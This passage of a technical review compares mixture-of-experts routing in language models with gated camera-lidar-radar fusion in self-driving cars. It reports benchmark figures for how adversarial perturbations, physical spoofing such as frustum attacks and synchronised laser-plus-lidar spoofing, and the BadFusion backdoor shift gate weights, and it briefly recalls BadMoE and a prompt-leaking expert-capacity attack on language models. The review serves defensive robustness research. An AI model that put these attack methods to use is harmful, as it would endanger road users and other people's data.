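Here x_i is the data from sensor i, f_i is the expert network for that sensor, and r(x) is a list of features taken from all the experts. The gate weights g_i come from a softmax, so F(x) is the same sum that a mixture-of-experts layer computes. The inputs are arranged differently, though. In a language model, the router and the selected experts all receive the same token, while here each expert receives only its own sensor's data and the gate receives features from every sensor. An attack on the camera can therefore change the lidar expert's weight but not its output.

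Mees and colleagues built their gate for a robot that detects people with a colour camera and a depth sensor. In a dark scene, the gate gave the camera an average weight of 0.38 and the depth sensor 0.62. On a test sequence of 1,066 frames, the gated network scored 80.4, compared with 71.6 for the depth sensor alone and 71.1 for a plain average of the two experts.

The formula fits some later designs less exactly. *Choosing Smartly* combines probabilities, so a corrupted camera with a weight of 0.38 can change the result by at most 0.38 if the gate's weights don't change. The networks in *Optimized Gated Deep Learning Architectures for Sensor Fusion* (2018) and *Robust Deep Multi-modal Learning Based on Gated Information Fusion Network* (2018) instead multiply internal features by the gate weights, and later layers process the result. These features may have no upper limit, so a very large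 feature can outweigh the other sensor even when its weight is small. *AG-Fusion* (2025) uses a gate of this general kind to detect objects in 3D with a camera and lidar.

### What the attacker gains by moving the gate

Suppose a car is 30 m away. Lidar measures 30 m, and an attacker has altered the camera image so that the camera's expert estimates 10 m. If the camera's gate weight is w, the fused estimate is

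w · 10 + (1 − w) · 30 = 30 − 20w.

| What the attacker changes | Camera estimate | Camera weight | Fused estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 m | 0.2 | 30 m |
| The gate only | 30 m | 0.8 | 30 m |
| The camera estimate only | 10 m | 0.2 | 26 m |
| Both | 10 m | 0.8 | 14 m |
| Both, with a gate that selects one sensor | 10 m | 1 | 10 m |

Changing the gate's weights has no effect when the sensors agree, just as switching between two experts is harmless when their outputs match. Changing only the camera expert's estimate has a limited effect. If that expert's weight is 0.2, the fused estimate would stay at 24 m or more even if the expert estimated 0 m, so an attacker who wants 14 m also has to change the weights.

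With two sensors and a softmax, a camera weight of 0.2 means the camera's score is 1.39 below lidar's, and a weight of 0.8 means it is 1.39 above. The attacker therefore has to shift the difference between the scores by 2.77. The size of the image change required depends on how sensitive the gate is to the camera's features.

A similar shift has occurred in a system whose weights come from a formula instead of a neural network. *Drift with Devil* (2020) attacked the part of a self-driving system that works out the vehicle's own position. It uses a Kalman filter to combine GPS and lidar, weighting each source by its estimated uncertainty. False GPS signals sometimes came to dominate the result, and the position error then grew exponentially, much as it did when the researchers removed lidar. They call this the take-over effect. Adding a good sensor therefore doesn't guarantee protection when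 the weighting can shift towards the bad one.

### Where the comparison holds

| | Experts in a language model | Sensors in a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | A prompt, which any expert may process | Often one sensor, whose data reaches only the experts that read it |
| What the gate reads | The attacked token | Usually features from all sensors, including the attacked one |
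| How the alternatives differ | Separate weights, often with similar outputs | Different physical measurements that overlap in part |
| Number of alternatives | 8 to 512 per layer in the models described earlier | Usually two to five |
| Selection | Hard: a few experts run | Often soft: every sensor counts a little |
| Other users' data | Often in the same batch | None |

Switching between experts does less harm when they are similar. Overlapping sensors have the same benefit, and they also let the gate detect when one sensor disagrees with the rest. Yang and colleagues measured the overlap by removing one input at a time. Their car detector scored 93.5 with all three inputs and between 90.4 and 93.2 with any two. A network that recognised kitchen activities from images, motion and sound got 30.2% of actions right with all three inputs, but only 21.9% to 25.6% with two. The car detector's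 inputs were therefore much closer to interchangeable.

Hard selection can reduce performance even without an attacker. When Mees and colleagues made their gate pick a single expert, the score fell from 80.4 to 71.0, about the same as the depth sensor alone. Some driving networks still select because it saves computation. Pan and colleagues describe one with three cameras and one lidar, in which the gate picks one camera at a time. An attacker only needs to push one camera's gate score above its rivals' for that camera to replace the others.

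### Tests with failed sensors

Most experiments on gated fusion simulate breakdowns, bad weather or dirt rather than attacks. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MoME, a detector designed to withstand such failures. It has three experts: one reads camera features, one reads lidar features, and one reads both. The detector examines a scene through a set of queries, each associated with a location where there might be an object. For each query, a router reads the camera and lidar features near that location and sends the query to one expert.

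They trained the experts, then froze them. While training the router, they removed the camera data a third of the time and the lidar data a third of the time, and taught the router to choose the expert that didn't need the missing data. The table shows where the trained router sent queries on nuScenes, a driving dataset, and the resulting mean average precision. CMT is an earlier fusion network with a single decoder and no router.

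| Condition | To the joint expert | To the lidar expert | To the camera expert | MoME | CMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors intact | 94% | 0% | 6% | 71.2 | 70.3 |
| No lidar data | 8% | 0% | 92% | 42.5 | 38.3 |
| No camera data | 0% | 100% | 0% | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Lidar sees only 120 degrees | 38% | 0% | 62% | 50.6 | 43.9 |
| Simulated mud on the cameras | 81% | 15% | 4% | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| Lidar points on some objects removed | 90% | 0% | 10% | 67.0 | 66.7 |

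The router adapted very well when a sensor's data was missing, but much less when the data was only damaged. With mud on the cameras, 85% of queries still went to an expert that used the camera, and MoME's gain over CMT was small. SparseFusion, another fusion network without such a router, scored 67.2 in that test. An attacker who alters each pixel slightly leaves the image looking even more normal than mud does, so a router trained on missing data is unlikely to steer queries away from the camera.

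The same figures give a rough idea of how much steering alone could lower the score. If an attacker made the router send nearly every query to the camera expert while both sensors worked, MoME would lose its lidar information and might score about 42.5 instead of 71.2. Sending every query to the lidar expert would lower the score less, to about 63.6. Park and colleagues didn't test an attack, so it is unknown how much the image or lidar data would have to change to move the router this far.

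Gates can also fail without being attacked. In *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019) report that existing gated networks don't always withstand sensor failure, because their weights can be inconsistent. They constrained the weights during training and added a helper network for each sensor, which improved results on clean and corrupted data, especially when several sensors were corrupted. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* shows that even a simple linear fusion model is not guaranteed to be robust to noise in one source.

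### Tests with an attacker

The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues. Their car detector used KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, and its inputs were a colour image, a depth map made from lidar, and a depth map estimated from a pair of camera images. The attacker had white-box access to the whole network, including the gate, and used ten steps of PGD to alter one input, changing each value by at most 16 levels on a 256-level scale.

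The paper compares several ways of combining the inputs. Plain fusion joins the features and is trained in the ordinary way. Gated fusion multiplies each input's features by learned weights and is trained on attacked inputs. The odd-one-out gate is the paper's own design. The figures are average precision for cars of medium difficulty.

| Fusion method | No attack | Colour image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
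|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Average of the three | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Gated fusion | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out gate | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Only the two unattacked inputs | n/a | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Plain fusion failed almost completely, although two of its three inputs were intact. Gated fusion did much better but still scored 33 to 51 points below a detector that ignored the attacked input. The gate could in principle have shut that input out, but it evidently didn't do so reliably. Yang and colleagues don't report the gate's weights for this network, so we don't know how much of the damage came from steering the gate.

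*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* found that camera-lidar detectors were usually more robust to an attack on one sensor than single-sensor networks, whereas Yang and colleagues found no significant advantage in their harder tasks. Network design may explain part of this difference, since the first study also found that combining data early was more robust than combining it late, unless the networks were adversarially trained. It also found that adversarial training on one sensor could make the network weaker against attacks on the other. This resembles the image classifiers in which training the experts weakened the routers.

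The most recent study, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), tested five networks against eight disturbances of camera images and three of radar data, and concludes that fusion isn't inherently robust. The networks relied mainly on the camera, while filtering and confidence weighting limited the influence of unreliable radar data. Weighting can therefore limit the harm from a bad sensor, but it protects less if the attacker can corrupt the sensor the network relies on most. The study proposes, as future work, gates that estimate each sensor's reliability.

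### Finding the sensor that disagrees

The odd-one-out gate closes most of the gap by comparing the inputs. With three inputs, it has four experts. Three of them each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses everything. A small network reads all the features and estimates the probability that each input is corrupted, as well as the probability that none is. These probabilities become the gate weights:

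output = Σ o_i(z) · e_i(z), summed over i = 1, …, 4,

where z holds the features of all three inputs, e_i is an expert and o_i its weight. If the attacker corrupts the colour image, only one of the four experts is free of it, so the gate has to give that expert nearly all the weight.

Yang and colleagues trained the gate and the experts on attacks against the current network and kept the feature extractors fixed, so they trained only about 3.3% of the car detector's parameters. The gate identified the attacked input between 93.5% and 98.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they replaced it with a random gate, average precision fell to 17.9 under attacks on the colour image, 1.8 on lidar depth and 1.1 on stereo depth. An attacker who could make the gate choose wrongly would therefore remove most of the protection.

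Their attack targeted the detector's final output and didn't also reward changes that misdirected the gate, so the odd-one-out gate might do worse against a joint attack like the one on the video classifier.

With only two sensors, the method also can't identify which one is wrong when they disagree, as with the 10 m and 30 m readings in the distance example. A radar reading of 30 m would settle the matter, but only if the attacker hasn't altered the radar too. Yang and colleagues tested one corrupted input at a time and left attacks on several to future work. Their stereo depth map and colour image both come from cameras, so a misleading object in the street could plausibly corrupt both. The two would then agree, and lidar would appear to be wrong.

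### Can a gate rely on confidence?

A simpler gate gives more weight to the sensor whose detector is more certain. Lou, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, built a version called UMoE:

1. Run the last part of each sensor's detector ten times with random connections switched off, and measure how much the results vary.
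2. Feed each sensor's detections and their uncertainties to an expert network for that sensor.
3. Let a gating network read both experts' features and assign every detection a new confidence score.
4. Pass the rescored detections to the network that fuses them.

UMoE adjusts the sensors' confidence scores before fusion rather than computing the weighted sum directly, so it resembles expert routing less closely. The figures below are average precision for cars on KITTI, for the UMoE version that uses the SECOND lidar detector.

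| Condition | Difficulty | Without UMoE | With UMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Easy | 91.6 | 90.3 |
| Altered camera image | Easy | 87.8 | 89.4 |
| Altered camera image | Moderate | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| Simulated bright light in the camera | Easy | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| Simulated bright light in the camera | Moderate | 78.3 | 81.8 |

Against the altered image, UMoE gained 1.6 points on easy cars and almost nothing on moderately difficult ones. It helped more against simulated glare. The attack was also a weak test of the gate, because Lou and colleagues computed it against the camera's detector alone, with four small steps. An attacker who knew about the gate would look for an image that makes the detector wrong with high confidence.

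Yang and colleagues measured how much that knowledge matters in their kitchen-activity test by comparing attacks computed against the whole network with attacks computed against a network with only one input. The table gives the share of actions recognised, with the range across the three possible targets.

| Fusion method | No attack | Attack computed on the whole network | Attack computed on a one-input network |
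|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fusion | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Gated fusion | 30.6% | 6.2–14.3% | 22.7–26.3% |
| Odd-one-out gate | 31.4% | 16.8–22.1% | 24.5–27.1% |

Gated fusion did nearly as well as the odd-one-out gate when the attacker ignored the gate, but much worse when the attacker took it into account. Plain fusion failed in both cases. A gate that resists attacks on a single sensor's detector may therefore not resist an attacker who can study the gate.

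Confidence is also a poor guide to ordinary faults. When Park and colleagues selected among their three experts by confidence instead of using a router, the system scored 33.4 on undamaged data, compared with 70.3 for the network with a single decoder, because confidence scores from separately trained experts weren't comparable. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tested gates outside driving, on systems that combine text with tabular data. When the text input failed in one system, both a simple combination and a confidence-based gate had an error of 0.450, compared with 0.294 for the best single input. Confidence in the damaged input had stayed high, so the gate couldn't detect the fault.

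A gate can even treat the wrong source as corrupted. In a test with images and sound, *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) found that a model with a fixed estimate of each source's reliability often marked the image as corrupted when the corruption was in the sound. An attacker might exploit this by corrupting the source that the gate usually gives more weight.

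### Attacks outside the laboratory's pixels

The tests above changed digital data directly. Physical attacks are closer to what a vehicle could meet, but most studies of them target fusion networks in general and don't measure a gate. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) uses adversarial patches, which are printed-style patterns, to attack only the camera, and argues that a fusion network is as weak as its most vulnerable sensor. The camera is a tempting target because attacking it costs less than attacking lidar.

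Attacks that keep the sensors consistent are harder for any gate to catch because they leave little disagreement to detect. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that simple false lidar points succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion algorithms. Its "frustum attack" places the false points along the camera's line of sight to a real object, so they stay largely consistent with the image, and it compromised all eight algorithms tested, including ones with camera-lidar fusion. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that misled camera and lidar together and evaded every fusion detector in the test.

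*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving perception, concludes that researchers have studied attacks on single sensors well but have done relatively little work on attacks that exploit sensor fusion itself. It proposes but does not test one such attack, which would aim an infrared laser at the camera while sending false lidar signals, so that the system detects an object that isn't there. The attacker would have to synchronise the two to within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and know approximately how the sensors are positioned relative to each other. Nobody appears to have measured how far a physical attack can shift a learned gate's weights in a moving vehicle.

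### Backdoors carry over, overflow does not

A sensor's branch can hide a backdoor, as a rarely used expert can in a language model. *BadFusion* (2024) poisoned the training data of camera-lidar detectors with a pattern in the camera image. When the pattern appeared in later images, the detector drew boxes of the wrong size or missed objects. The researchers assumed that an attacker wouldn't have matching lidar data, so they estimated it from the camera image alone. Earlier backdoors in 3D detectors relied on lidar triggers, which are easier to notice and less practical on a road.

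This supports the idea that one corrupted branch can control the fused result, but it doesn't show that a trigger can also raise that branch's gate weight. BadMoE's trigger sends tokens to altered experts. An equivalent backdoor in sensor gating would need a trigger that both activates the corrupted branch and makes the gate favour it. A camera trigger reaches the camera's branch anyway, so the attacker would need to manipulate the gate only if it normally gave the camera a low weight, such as at night.

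Capacity overflow has no equivalent in the gated designs described here. In a soft gate, every sensor's branch runs on every frame, so there is no queue to fill. MoME routes each query to its highest-scoring expert, but doesn't limit how many queries an expert may take. The attack that leaks another user's prompt also fails, both because there is no capacity limit and because a single vehicle's batch contains no other user's data. It could work only if an operator processed recordings from many vehicles together on a server, and the network either had a shared cap or had experts select inputs from across the vehicles' data.
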